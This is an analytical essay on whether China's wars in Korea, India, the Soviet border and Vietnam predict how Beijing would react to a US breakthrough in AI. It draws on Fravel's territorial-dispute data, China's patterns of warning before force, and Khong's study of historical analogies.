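# China's border wars as a guide to how it would respond to a rival's AI breakthrough

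## What is being compared, and who draws the comparison?

The People's Republic of China (PRC), which the Communist Party founded in 1949, fought in Korea, against India, against the Soviet Union and against Vietnam between 1950 and 1979. Some analysts read these wars as evidence that Chinese leaders generally use force when they see their position getting worse and expect to be worse off if they wait. The United States and China now compete over artificial intelligence (AI), and the same reasoning extends easily to a day when American developers pull far ahead. The argument has three steps.

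1. In past disputes, the PRC used force when its position was worsening.
2. A US breakthrough in AI would worsen China's position.
3. So China may use force in response to a US breakthrough in AI.

In this kind of argument, the past event is the source case, and the event someone applies it to is the target case. This comparison has four source cases, and its target case has not happened.

In October 1950 Chinese troops attacked the US-led forces advancing through North Korea towards the Chinese border. In 1962 Chinese troops attacked Indian troops in the Himalayas, where India had been setting up outposts on land that China claimed. In March 1969 Chinese soldiers ambushed Soviet border troops on the Ussuri River, and months of clashes followed. In 1979 China invaded northern Vietnam, which had grown close to the Soviet Union and had invaded Cambodia, a Chinese ally. All four conflicts took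 place on or near China's borders, but "border wars" is a loose name for them, because the location of the border was not at issue in Korea and was only a small part of the dispute with Vietnam.

The inference depends heavily on the word "position". In the Himalayas it meant who held which ridge and who could bring more troops to it, while in the AI case it means China's whole standing against the United States, including its ability to refuse American demands. A government that fights to stop a neighbour's outposts would not necessarily fight to stop a rival's research, though it might care far more about the research. A list of wars also leaves out the times when China's position weakened and it bargained or did nothing. The political scientist M. Taylor Fravel set out to address this omission by counting China's compromises along with its fights.

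### The claim that Beijing shoots first

Michael Beckley and Hal Brands (2021) put the first step about as strongly as anyone has. They argue in *The Atlantic* that when a threat to its interests mounts, Beijing "shoots first to gain the advantage of surprise" rather than waiting for an attack. They trace each war to a fear about the future. In Korea, China feared that the Americans would conquer the North and eventually use it as a base against China. To prevent that, a destitute state barely a year old risked nuclear retaliation and took almost a million casualties, by their count. In their account, Indian outposts were the ostensible reason for the 1962 war, but the deeper cause was fear of encirclement by India, the United States, the Soviet Union and the Chinese Nationalists on Taiwan. In 1969 Chinese leaders feared that they were Moscow's next target. In 1979 Deng Xiaoping, by then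 China's leader, saw Soviet forces in Vietnam as part of an encirclement that would only get worse. Beckley and Brands add three crises, in 1954–55, 1958 and 1995–96, when China fired artillery or missiles at or near Taiwanese territory.

Others have also found a pattern. The Japan Times' *The art of war Chinese style* (2012) treated the attack on India as the template for 1969 and 1979, and for China's seizures of islands and reefs in 1974, 1988 and 1995. Vijay Gokhale, a former foreign secretary of India, comes closer to the wording of the first step in his book *China's Wars* (2026), which the Indian news site The Wire excerpted. Gokhale holds that China uses force after other means have failed, or when its leaders believe that the situation is turning irreversibly against them. He finds that the force is usually limited in scope and duration, because China wants to shock the other side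 and then negotiate. Someone who applied Gokhale's account to AI would therefore predict a short, sharp blow followed by talks, rather than a general war.

The obvious objection is that China has not fought a major war since 1979. Brands and Beckley answered in Foreign Policy in February 2024 that circumstances shape a country's behaviour no less than its strategic tradition does, and that China's circumstances are changing fast. According to Air University's *Book Review*, their book *Danger Zone* compares China with Imperial Germany before the First World War and Imperial Japan before the Second, powers that became aggressive as their growth slowed and rivals encircled them. The answer is reasonable, but it limits how far the border wars can serve as a guide. If circumstances matter that much, the wars of 1950 to 1979 help predict China's conduct in a later crisis only so far as the circumstances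 match, and they cannot be taken as proof of a fixed national habit.

All of this concerns conventional war, especially over Taiwan. An AI breakthrough is a different kind of event, and we need to describe it before comparing it with a border clash on a river.

### What an AI breakthrough might look like

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scenario in which an American company, working with the US government, builds a system that can do almost all remote work. The United States holds about 80 percent of the world's AI chips, and no other state has stolen the system. Chinese officials worry that the Americans will use it for AI research and start an "intelligence explosion", in which each improvement speeds up the next. Beijing threatens a "hot war" if the work continues. To avoid a war that might go nuclear, the two governments agree to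 let China verify that American development is moving slowly. China might also get the previous generation of models or a share of the economic gains. The scenario is set in early 2026, which has passed, but it is still useful here because it combines a large American lead, a Chinese government that knows about it, and a threat of force.

The system in this story is roughly what people mean by artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. The Chinese officials fear that the next step will be superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. No foreign state has managed to steal the system's model weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up a trained AI model. Anyone who obtains that file can copy it, so a successful theft could close much of the gap overnight.

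From here on, "breakthrough" means an advance that gives one state, or seems to give it, a large lead in AI over its rival. The definition includes apparent leads because leaders act on what they believe. Karl Mueller argues in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND, that decision-makers' expectations about AGI matter more for the risk of war than the actual rate of progress.

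A breakthrough would worsen China's position most if it gave the United States a decisive advantage, a lead so large that China could no longer resist US demands. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, doubt that AI will make such a lead possible, since the leader would have to blunt the other side's nuclear retaliation, but they think the fear of it could still push a government towards extreme measures. To have that fear, an adversary would have to believe that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on track to get one, and that Washington would use it to threaten the adversary's survival. Doubt about any of these weakens the second step of the inference. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, adds that a state that builds AGI does not gain power automatically, because it must first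 put the technology to profitable or military use, which may prove slow or unworkable.

Beijing could target the supply of chips to American laboratories instead of the laboratories themselves. Factories in Taiwan make virtually all of the most advanced AI chips. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) argue in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* that if Chinese leaders concluded that the United States was nearing a true breakthrough and that China was progressing too slowly, they might move against Taiwan sooner to cut off the chips. This incentive would weaken as chip plants in Arizona became able to operate without Taiwan, which Powers-Riggs and Bresnick do not expect before 2030. Of the AI scenarios, this one most resembles the border wars because it involves land that Beijing claims and an opportunity that shrinks with time. But they insist that political considerations would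 remain the main influence on any decision about Taiwan, so an invasion in the year of an AI breakthrough would be weak evidence that the breakthrough had caused it.

The comparison also depends on the difference between preventive and preemptive attacks. A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, while a preemptive attack is meant to head off a strike that the attacker believes is imminent. The difference matters legally, since Mueller notes that preemptive war may be lawful and merely preventive war usually is not. Authors still confuse the terms. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) warn of a "preemptive" attack on American data centres and chip plants, but the attack they describe would be preventive, because it would aim to keep superintelligence from being built. In Beckley and Brands's account, China's wars in Korea and Vietnam were preventive,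 because Chinese leaders feared what the other side might do in time. China's action in 1969, when it feared being Moscow's next target, was closer to preemption.

### Who applies the wars to AI

Hardly anyone explicitly uses China's border wars to predict how it would respond to a rival's AI breakthrough. Many authors think a state falling behind in AI might attack the leader, but they reach that conclusion through other arguments.

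*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states will deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening sabotage, and it draws its precedents from the early nuclear age. Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and American officials in the early 1960s seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. China is the intended victim in the second example. Mueller uses Japan in 1941 as his example of a state that went to war out of strategic desperation, and he thinks it plausible that Chinese leaders facing a decisive loss in the AI race might feel similarly. He also cautions that they might have no interest in attacking, because they could let the Americans get to AGI first, steal or copy the results and put them to better use.

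Katzke and Futerman rely on a theory of international politics in which states put their own survival first, and on a war game in which the runners-up in the race regularly entered direct military conflict. On China, they discuss its nuclear doctrine and recent nuclear build-up. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) contains the historical claim in its most general form, that states fearing a rival's decisive advantage have resorted to preventive war. It then gives reasons for doubt, including that policymakers with no experience of such AI may dismiss the danger as science fiction. The paper's example of a government risking nuclear war is the United States in the Cuban missile crisis.

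The most explicit step-by-step version is in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* by Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. He estimates a roughly 70 percent chance that China would expect a near-total loss of power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If China does expect this, he sees a roughly 60 percent chance of Chinese attacks or sabotage that delay American AI by at least six months, which makes the combined chance about 42 percent. His reasons are strategic, such as the value that states place on sovereignty and the difficulty of trusting American promises. He appeals to China's past conduct only once, and that record makes its threats look less credible. China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little, so Washington might mistake a real threat for a bluff.

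The Chinese reaction tends to appear in planning documents without any argument. In the verification scenario, Beijing threatens war because a rival's superintelligence would endanger it, and the scenario then moves on to the treaty. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that the US government plan in detail for a nuclear-armed adversary that becomes convinced an American project is close to a decisive advantage and threatens strikes, up to and including nuclear ones. Neither passage cites 1950 or 1962. A reader who knows the claim that Beijing shoots first will find the threat believable, and to that extent the analogy is an unstated assumption. But the planners may equally be relying on a general theory about any great power, or preparing for the worst.

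If every great power would strike in response to a rival's AI breakthrough, China's border wars don't help forecast what China would do. They help only if they show that Beijing is readier to strike than another government would be, or that it strikes in a different way.

*China derangement syndrome*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, explicitly brings China's record into the AI debate and draws the opposite lesson, that China is not an aggressive nation. According to the post, China has never attacked a country that it does not border and has compromised on almost all its land disputes in Central and Southeast Asia, often taking the smaller share, with India as the exception. Commenters objected that a state can conquer a great deal by attacking only its neighbours, and that the original post left out Taiwan. One added that restraint may simply have served China's interests while it was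 growing rich. The post argues against the fear that a China with superior AI would overthrow Western governments, so it concerns a China that is winning. A country that is peaceful when ahead could still be dangerous when it thinks it is about to lose.

### The other side of the race

The four wars are evidence about China only. They don't show how Washington would react to a Chinese breakthrough, which is an important omission. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) judge preventive war over AGI unlikely, but more likely to be fought to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. In the scenario above the monopoly is American, so by their ranking the United States is the more likely attacker. If China led instead, the question would still be partly about Washington, and CNAS already recommends that US officials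 rehearse when and how they might intervene to stop a Chinese AGI.

The inference about China depends on how closely an AI contest resembles a territorial one, and the two may differ in four ways. First, soldiers can watch a rival build outposts, whereas AGI might emerge in a way that is, in CNAS's phrase, "neither discrete nor observable". Second, the time pressure may differ, since a government that expects to catch up has less reason to strike early than one that expects to fall further behind. Third, the targets differ. In 1962 the PLA could drive Indian troops off disputed ground, but an AI project consists of data centres, files and people, most of them deep inside the rival's territory. Fourth, any Chinese attack on an American AI project would set two nuclear-armed states against each other. Of the four wars, only the 1969 clash did so. India had no nuclear weapons in 1962, Vietnam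 had none in 1979, and in Korea only the American side had them.

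## What do China's territorial wars show?

*Power Shifts and Escalation* (Fravel 2007) is the most systematic test of the claim that China fights when its position is worsening, but it covers only territorial disputes. Fravel counted 23 between 1949 and 2005. China used force in six and offered concessions in seventeen. The two groups overlap, because China fought over its eastern border with the Soviet Union and its land border with Vietnam and later signed boundary agreements on both. It had neither fought over the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls, nor settled that dispute. China has taken by force less than 3 percent of the land it has contested.

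The counts depend on definitions. For Fravel a territorial dispute is a conflict over who owns a piece of land, including islands but not fishing or seabed zones. The use of force means occupying territory, or a blockade, raid, clash or war. He left out small clashes between border guards unless China seized land, and otherwise required at least a battalion or its naval equivalent. By this standard China used force 16 times in six disputes:

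- Taiwan: clashes over coastal islands (1950–54), the shelling of Jinmen (1954), the seizure of the Dachen Islands (1955), the shelling of Jinmen and Mazu (1958) and missile tests (1995–96).
- The border with India: expansion in Aksai Chin (1959–61), the offensive of 1962, clashes at Nathu La (1967) and the occupation of Sumdurong Chu (1986).
- The eastern border with the Soviet Union: the ambush on Zhenbao Island (1969).
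- The land border with Vietnam: assaults on hilltops in 1980, 1981 and 1984.
- The Paracel Islands: the seizure of the Crescent Group from South Vietnam (1974).
- The Spratly Islands: the occupation of six reefs and islets (1988) and of Mischief Reef (1994).

China made substantial concessions to Burma and Kazakhstan, although it had large military advantages over both. This suggests that it did not simply take land whenever it could, since its weakest neighbours would then have suffered most.

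### How a slipping claim leads to force

Fravel attributes the difference to China's bargaining power in each dispute. A state's bargaining power depends on the share of the contested land it holds and the military force it can use across the whole contested area. Military force here means the local balance of forces, because a country with a huge army may have few troops to spare for a remote ridge.

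Both sides in a dispute try to strengthen their position by moving in troops, fortifying posts, building roads or holding elections on the disputed land. As long as each can match the other, neither has a new reason to fight. When one side cannot keep up, its leaders start to think that they are losing and that any later settlement will be worse than one they could get today. Waiting then looks worse than fighting, if they have the means to fight. They may seize land, or they may strike to show that they will defend their claim. This is the reasoning behind a preventive attack, applied to a piece of land. Fravel adds that leaders react more strongly when the land is valuable and when they face other threats at home or abroad.

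China has fought both for strong claims that were weakening and for claims that were already weak. On land its claims were mostly strong, and it fought the only neighbours with enough troops to threaten them: India, the Soviet Union and Vietnam. Offshore its claims were weak, because it held little or none of the land it claimed. The same decline worries a state more when its claim is already weak, and even a political act can look dangerous. In July 1954, while the United States and Taiwan were discussing a defence treaty, Mao Zedong told the Politburo that China must "destroy the possibility" of their signing it. China began shelling Jinmen in September, but the United States and Taiwan signed the treaty in December.

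China went to war over its border with India in 1962, when India was setting up posts along the whole western part of the disputed border and China was recovering from famine and facing unrest in Xinjiang. In 1986 and 1987 the two armies confronted each other again, after China occupied an observation post that Indian troops had left for the winter. This time the Indian advance covered a small area, China could match the Indian deployments, and the Chinese government was secure at home. Both sides pulled some troops back in August 1987.

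Fravel concedes that the theory doesn't explain the three assaults on Vietnamese hilltops, which he attributes to China's wider rivalry with Hanoi and Moscow. He finds the reasons for the occupation of Mischief Reef unclear, and his account of the 1967 clashes is tentative because sources are scarce. Most of the 16 uses of force are still consistent with declining bargaining power.

The mechanism is not specific to China. Fravel suggests that it also helps explain Pakistan's attack on India in 1965 and Turkey's invasion of Cyprus in 1974. It also fits India's conduct before its 1962 war with China. By late 1961 Indian intelligence believed that China had set up as many as 21 new posts and taken control of another 4,600 square kilometres, so Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru ordered Indian troops forward. Each government thought it was making up lost ground. The study is therefore good evidence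 that governments fight when their territorial claims are slipping, but weaker evidence that Beijing is more willing to do so than others.

### Two of the four wars were about something else

Only two of the four wars compared with AI, those of 1962 and 1969, are among Fravel's 16 cases. He excludes the invasion of Vietnam in 1979 because China's main purpose was to deter Soviet and Vietnamese expansion in Southeast Asia. The intervention in Korea in 1950 falls outside his definition because China was not claiming the land it fought on. China did dispute 1,165 square kilometres along its border with North Korea, but the two governments settled the dispute by treaty in 1962 without fighting.

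Calling all four "border wars" therefore applies Fravel's findings to two wars they don't cover, the Korean and Vietnamese wars. This matters because those two wars concerned the general balance of power around China, which makes them in one way closer to the AI case. But they lack the careful accounting that makes Fravel's study valuable, because nobody has counted, for comparison, the times when China's general position worsened and it did not fight.

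Even China's 1962 war with India was about more than the border. Godwin and Miller (2013) argue in *China's Forbearance Has Limits*, a US National Defense University study, that Beijing's main concern was its control of Tibet. The CIA had supported Tibetan insurgents, the Dalai Lama had fled to India after the 1959 revolt, and China's only military road into Tibet ran through land that India claimed.

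### The four wars compared

Godwin and Miller describe all four wars, and Fravel gives more detail on 1962 and 1969. Their accounts support the following comparison.

| | Korea, 1950 | India, 1962 | Soviet Union, 1969 | Vietnam, 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What Beijing saw | US-led forces about to overrun an ally and reach the Chinese border | 70 new Indian posts along the disputed border, plus unrest in Xinjiang and fears for Tibet | Twice as many Soviet infantry divisions in the region, aggressive patrols, and the invasion of Czechoslovakia | Vietnam allying with Moscow and invading Cambodia |
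| Over what period | About four months | About eleven months | About five years | About a year |
| What it warned | That it would step in if US troops crossed the 38th parallel | That its patience was limited and it would defend itself | Possibly nothing that amounted to a warning of war | That Vietnam would "meet the punishment it deserves" |
| What it attacked | US-led and South Korean troops in North Korea | Indian troops along the disputed border | A Soviet patrol on Zhenbao Island | Northern Vietnam, along several routes |
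| What it aimed at | Saving North Korea and keeping US forces off its border | Stopping the posts, securing Tibet and forcing talks | Deterring Soviet pressure, and perhaps opening the way to Washington | Punishing Vietnam and showing Moscow that China would act |
| How it stopped | Armistice in July 1953 | China declared a ceasefire in November and withdrew | Clashes went on until the two premiers met in September | China ended the attack in March, and Vietnam stayed in Cambodia until 1989 |

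Gokhale's pattern of a short attack followed by talks only partly fits these wars. China kept the fighting short in 1962 and 1979, but India still refused its terms for talks and Vietnam did not leave Cambodia. The Korean War lasted almost three more years after China entered. Talks resumed in 1969, but only after months of clashes that Godwin and Miller judge Beijing could not have foreseen.

The Korean case also shows how a warning can change on its way to the other side. In late September 1950, *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Kirk) to the Secretary of State* (1950) passed on a report from K.M. Panikkar, India's ambassador in Beijing, that Chinese leaders had apparently concluded that if US forces entered North Korea, their real aim would be to carry the war into China and restore the Nationalists to power. Zhou Enlai, China's premier and foreign minister, then warned publicly that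 China would not "stand idle" if imperialists invaded its neighbour, as China Mail reported in *S. Koreans Cross 38th Parallel* (1950).

On 3 October Zhou told Panikkar directly that if American troops crossed the 38th parallel, the line that had divided the two Koreas, China would take charge of the matter, according to the Wilson Center's *Transcript of Conversation between Zhou Enlai and K.M. Panikkar* (1950). Panikkar said that American troops might cross within 12 hours, while India would need 18 to do anything useful. Zhou replied that this was the Americans' business. Two days later Webb, in *The Acting Secretary of State to Certain Diplomatic and Consular Offices* (1950), gave American embassies a more specific version of Zhou's message, in which China would send troops if US forces crossed but not if only South Koreans did. The published Chinese text contains neither an explicit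 promise of troops nor an explicit exemption for South Koreans. By 13 October the Chinese leadership had agreed to enter the war, and Mao, in *Telegram Mao Zedong to Zhou Enlai* (1950), suggested attacking South Korean troops first.

The ambush of 1969 was a much smaller operation. According to CCP Watch (2019), China prepared it many months in advance, and Chinese official histories record that the patrols had orders to win a short engagement and withdraw to safe ground. About 300 Chinese soldiers attacked on 2 March. The Soviet side started a second battle in mid-March. *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute* (2014) reports that this battle involved several thousand regular troops and heavy equipment, whereas local forces had fought the first. Moscow kept up the pressure through the summer and hinted that it might strike Chinese nuclear sites. Of the four wars, this is the clearest case of China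 starting a fight it meant to keep small and losing control of its size.

### Warnings before force

Beckley and Brands stress that China likes to attack by surprise, while Godwin and Miller find that it nearly always warns first. Both can be true. In 1979 Vietnam had every reason to expect an attack but did not know where or when it would come. In 1950 Chinese troops crossed the Yalu River at night, after their government had said it might send them.

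China's warnings escalate in both authority and wording. The lowest-level warnings are remarks by a foreign ministry spokesman or a provincial official, and the highest are government statements, speeches by the top leaders and editorials in *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper. Early on, China tends to accuse the other side of "playing with fire". Later it states that its forbearance has limits, and finally it tells the opponent not to complain that nobody warned it.

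China escalated its warnings in steps before it attacked Vietnam. In July 1978 border officials in two Chinese provinces protested that Vietnam was driving ethnic Chinese across the border. By November the foreign ministry was warning Hanoi not to mistake restraint for weakness. On 25 December a *People's Daily* editorial announced that Vietnam had "gone far enough" and added, "don't complain later that we did not give you clear warning in advance." China attacked almost eight weeks later, on 17 February 1979. A similar editorial had appeared on 22 September 1962, four weeks before China attacked India. China had also given private warnings. Declassified Chinese documents described by The Hindu include one from a senior Chinese official to an Indian diplomat about three months before the war.

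However, a warning's stated subject can be misleading. Chinese editorials before the 1979 war complained mostly about border incidents, but they hardened just after Vietnam signed its treaty with Moscow and again as it invaded Cambodia. An observer who counted only border incidents would have missed these causes of the crisis.

China has also issued escalating warnings and then held back. Between 1965 and 1968 it warned the United States against invading North Vietnam and sent anti-aircraft and construction units there. American ground forces never invaded the North, and China stayed out of the ground war. In 1991 it warned Taiwan against moving towards independence, and the tension eased after the pro-independence party lost an election. In 1999 Taiwan's president described relations with the mainland as "special state-to-state" relations, and Beijing's warnings became the sharpest of any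 crisis since the Cold War. They faded after President Bill Clinton reaffirmed the US "one-China" policy. In 2003 and 2004 Beijing objected to Taiwan's planned referendums, which went ahead but failed.

These cases help distinguish a serious Chinese threat from another empty "final warning", the problem that Delaney raised. Godwin and Miller advise readers to look at who is speaking, because minor commentators use the same phrases as *People's Daily* editorials. But even a top-level warning may not lead to an attack, as China issued such warnings in 1999 and did not attack. It is also uncertain whether China would have fought in the cases where the other side stopped short, since Godwin and Miller write only that deterrence "apparently" succeeded there.

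They see 1969 as the one possible exception to the rule that China warns before it risks a major war. They also say Beijing might prefer to strike without warning if it could win quickly and leave the opponent unable to respond. Their nearest example is China's seizure of the Paracels from South Vietnam in 1974, after US forces had withdrawn, but even then China had threatened force earlier that month. They doubt that Beijing would expect such an outcome from an attack on the United States, but warn that its reluctance to confront American forces may fade as its own forces improve.

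### Coercion since 1979

In the book excerpt that The Wire published, Gokhale argues that China has fought no major wars since 1979 because it has changed its methods, though it is as willing to use force as before. It now relies mostly on "grey-zone" coercion, pressure that stops short of open war. In the South China Sea it uses coast guard ships and fishing boats that act as a militia. Around Taiwan it holds military exercises, and along the Indian border it builds roads and moves troops forward. Gokhale also lists economic sanctions, cyber operations and information warfare as tools. The aim is to make small gains without provoking a decisive response. He warns that Chinese leaders may misjudge how much an opponent will tolerate, so that a limited move grows into a larger conflict.

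George Mason University's *New Schar School Book on China Coercion Policy Gets Rave Review* (2024) reports on a book by the political scientist Ketian Zhang, who finds that China has a similar range of diplomatic, economic, grey-zone and military means of coercion. In a review, Gokhale praised the book for explaining why China is selective about whom it coerces, when and how.

Godwin and Miller drew a milder conclusion from much the same conduct at sea. They noted in 2013 that for 24 years China had not used its armed forces to eject other states from the reefs they held in the South China Sea. It had civilian agencies patrol disputed waters, partly to avoid escalation and the political damage of looking aggressive. Gokhale's reading suggests that China might well go back to war if grey-zone pressure stopped working, while Godwin and Miller's suggests that it would still have the same reasons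 for caution. Recent conduct alone can't show which reading is right, because grey-zone pressure has so far carried little risk of a major war.

Gokhale's evidence has gaps as well. In The Wire's *Decoding Beijing's Coercion Tactics* (2026), Joe Thomas Karackattu, a professor of international relations at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, points out that Gokhale's book avoids the two most relevant recent cases on the Indian border, the Doklam standoff of 2017 and the deadly Galwan clash of 2020. He also thinks that Gokhale never shows that grey-zone coercion is unique to China.

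Gokhale's claim about the timing of China's attack on India also looks doubtful. He thinks it unlikely to be a coincidence that the attack came during the Cuban missile crisis, when Washington and Moscow were busy elsewhere. But by Fravel's chronology, the Chinese general staff issued its advance order on 8 October 1962, two weeks before President John F. Kennedy told the world about the missiles. The crisis can hardly have been the reason for the attack, though it may have made it safer.

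### Rival explanations

Fravel's theory competes with several others, and they lead to different expectations about AI. The closest rival is the idea of closing windows, which the political scientist Thomas Christensen developed in *Windows and War*. Beckley and Brands rely on it in *What Will Drive China to War?* They summarise Christensen's view as being that China fights when a window of vulnerability is opening or a window of opportunity is closing. Fravel acknowledges a debt to Christensen, but his own argument concerns China's bargaining power in a particular dispute rather than its overall position in the world, which is Christensen's subject.

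Christensen's version therefore fits the AI case better, but it is harder to test. A state's overall position is always getting worse in some respect, so anyone looking back from a war can usually find a closing window. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Closing Window* (2025) applies a version of the idea to present-day China, describing the country's options as narrowing and its timelines as speeding up. It warns that this could push Beijing into reckless escalation, but argues that deterrence and ways out of a crisis could prevent a war.

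A second explanation is deterrence. Godwin and Miller hold that China used significant force mainly after it had tried and failed to stop an opponent by threatening war. This overlaps with Fravel's account, since the opponent's action usually weakened China's position as well. The two explanations differ when a rival grows stronger without doing anything China has threatened to fight over. China would then have a new reason to fight under Fravel's theory of closing windows, but not under deterrence. If the deterrence explanation is right, China's response to an AI breakthrough would depend heavily on whether Beijing had told Washington which step in AI it would not accept.

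Fravel rejects one variant of the deterrence argument, that China fights in one dispute to look tough in others. He notes that China compromised in many disputes in the early 1960s, when a reputation for toughness would have been useful. He also rejects the idea that China strikes when a rival is distracted or weak. China ambushed Soviet troops in 1969 as Soviet forces were growing, and it did not become more belligerent over Taiwan while the United States was fighting in Iraq.

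Some authors argue that Chinese leaders have gone to war to rally the public or defeat rivals at home. Gokhale gives these domestic motives a large role. He suggests that Mao fought India partly to repair his image after the Great Leap Forward, the economic campaign that had ended in famine, and that Deng Xiaoping used the war with Vietnam in his struggle with Hua Guofeng, then the party's chairman. Karackattu calls both claims tenuous. Hua himself backed the proposal to attack Vietnam at a Politburo meeting on 31 December 1978, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that Deng used the war against him.

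Fravel accepts that domestic politics influenced the timing of the 1958 shelling, when Mao wanted to mobilise the country for the Great Leap Forward. Apart from that case, he finds that trouble at home has often made China more willing to compromise. In *Strong borders, secure nation* (2008), he describes China making concessions to its neighbours in return for help against ethnic rebellion. In *The Myth of Chinese Diversionary War*, Fravel (2023) argues that turmoil at home won't lead Beijing to start a war as a distraction, but makes Chinese leaders more likely to react to a threat from abroad.

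### The wars that did not happen

The four wars alone are weak evidence that China fights when its position is worsening. Its position was worsening before each of them, but leaders who choose war nearly always point to a growing danger. Much of what historians know about Beijing's thinking comes from memoirs and official histories published in China, and China officially described its attacks on India and Vietnam as counterattacks in self-defence.

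Fravel improves on a list of wars by including peaceful disputes and the quiet years in violent ones. But he counts disputes and uses of force, not declines in China's position. Some of the declines that did not lead to force appear in his narrative. In 1959 South Vietnam evicted Chinese fishermen from several of the Paracels, and China, which lacked the navy to respond, let it happen. In the 1970s Soviet troop numbers on the border kept rising, but China did not attack again. Fravel argues that China's position stabilised because it moved reserves north and Soviet patrols became less assertive. That is plausible, but he might have called the same build-up a decline if China had attacked.

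The quiet cases also show that a rival can sometimes stop a decline from ending in war. In the spring of 1962 Chiang Kai-shek, the Nationalist leader on Taiwan, was mobilising to invade a mainland weakened by famine, and China sent five divisions to the coast. On 23 June the American ambassador in Warsaw told his Chinese counterpart that Washington had no intention of supporting an attack. The invasion never came, and China did not strike. American assurances also helped calm the crises over Taiwan in 1999 and 2002. In all three cases, though, the United States only had to disown something Taiwan's leaders had said or planned, not give up a project of its own.

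## How do historical analogies mislead people who decide about war?

American leaders have used one of China's four wars as a guide to a later decision. When President Lyndon Johnson was deciding in 1965 whether to send American troops into combat in South Vietnam, he and his advisers often compared the choice with Korea in 1950. In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong asked whether leaders reason with such comparisons or only use them to defend what they have already decided.

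Khong concludes that leaders do reason with historical analogies, and that they use an analogy for six tasks. It helps them work out what kind of situation they face, how much is at stake and what to do, and then judge whether that response will succeed, whether it is morally right and what dangers it carries. The table applies the six tasks to Korea and Vietnam.

| Task | What Korea suggested to officials in 1965 | What was true of Vietnam |
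|---|---|---|
| Defining the situation | A communist North was invading a separate state in the South | Most of the communist guerrillas, the Viet Cong, came from the South |
| Judging the stakes | Unless America resisted, communist states would attack elsewhere | Laos and Cambodia also fell in 1975, but the rest of South-East Asia did not |
| Suggesting a response | Send American troops | The enemy could often avoid battle and recruit among the people the troops had come to defend |
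| Predicting success | American troops had saved South Korea | South Vietnam fell in 1975 |
| Judging moral standing | It is right to help the victim of an invasion | People disagreed over whether this was an invasion or a rebellion |
| Seeing the dangers | China might enter the war if US forces invaded the North | US ground forces did not invade the North, and China stayed out of the ground war |

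The answers depend on one another. Someone who sees a war as an invasion will easily accept that outside troops can repel it and that sending them is just. A mistake in defining the situation therefore affects nearly every later answer.

Officials had reason to doubt the definition. DocsTeach, an education site of the US National Archives, describes a 1963 memo in which the State Department official William Jorden wrote that it would be an error to regard outside infiltration as decisive. He found that the Viet Cong drew their manpower mainly from the South Vietnamese population. Two years later he wrote "Aggression from the North", in which the department made the official case for its policy and denied that the war was a spontaneous local rebellion. American Diplomacy's *From the Korean to the Vietnam Wars* (2011) argues that the major communist powers directed the Korean War so fully that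 local communists' aims hardly counted, while the conflict in Vietnam had local roots. If so, American officials understood Korea well enough but were wrong to apply it to Vietnam.

President Harry Truman and his officials had themselves understood Korea by analogy with the 1930s. In July 1950 Truman told Congress that the free nations had learned "the fateful lesson of the 1930's", that appeasement leads to more aggression and finally to war. Officials who compared Vietnam with Korea were therefore also indirectly comparing it with Hitler's Germany.

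Khong also uses the Korean analogy to explain the kind of war Johnson chose. Johnson bombed the North gradually, and in July 1965 he approved a large increase in ground troops, but he did not call up the reserves or invade the North. Wanting to stop communism might explain why he fought, but not why he limited the war in these ways. Khong attributes the restraint to the memory of 1950, when China attacked American forces that had crossed the 38th parallel. The analogy misled officials about whom they would be fighting, but it was probably a good guide to the danger from China, which was again warning Washington not to invade a neighbouring country.

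### Would officials have decided the same way without Korea?

The political scientist Gavan Duffy objected in *Give Structure Its Due* (2002) that Khong had underestimated structural constraints, the conditions that limit what leaders can do and how they see their choices. In 1965 these included the Cold War, America's commitments to its allies and the policy of containing communism. On this view, officials may have found the Korean analogy convincing because containment had already led them to see local wars as tests of American resolve.

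*Reassessment of U.S. Objectives in South Vietnam*, an official American document from 1964, is evidence for Duffy's reading. It warns that the loss of South Vietnam would increase the threat to countries from India to Japan, and that the rest of the world regards the conflict as a "test case" of whether America can help a country resist a communist "war of liberation". An official could reach this view of the stakes from containment without thinking about the Korean War.

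Khong replied in *The Agent–Structure Debate and America's Vietnam Options* that Duffy had misinterpreted his assumptions and neglected recent research that supported his findings. He added that Duffy had asked scholars to show how leaders and structures shape each other but had not done so himself. Duffy (2003) answered in *The Agent-Structure Co-Constitution and the Vietnam Commitment Decisions* that Khong's defence rested on a false division between leaders and structures.

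The dissent of George Ball, a senior State Department official, shows that the constraints left some room for choice. In 1961 he warned that sending troops to Vietnam could lead to a long war far more serious than Korea, because America would be entangling itself in a revolution with strong anticolonial overtones instead of repelling an open invasion. When he told President John F. Kennedy that 300,000 American soldiers would be there within five years, Kennedy told him he was crazy. On 1 July 1965, according to ADST, an American association that collects diplomats' recollections, Ball told Johnson that nobody could promise victory however many hundreds of thousands of troops he sent. Ball worked under the same Cold War conditions as his colleagues and knew the same history. But his dissent does not prove that the Korean analogy decided the matter for everyone else, because he may simply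 have judged the military prospects better.

It is also hard to infer how people reasoned from what they decided. In *For Those Condemned to Study the Past*, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff describes two decades of research that modelled the judgments of experts such as radiologists. A simple weighted sum of the available facts predicted their decisions very well, although the experts said they reasoned in much more complicated ways. Because a model can match people's decisions without describing their thinking, Khong's account and a purely structural one could both fit the decisions of 1965, just as several theories fit China's decisions to fight.

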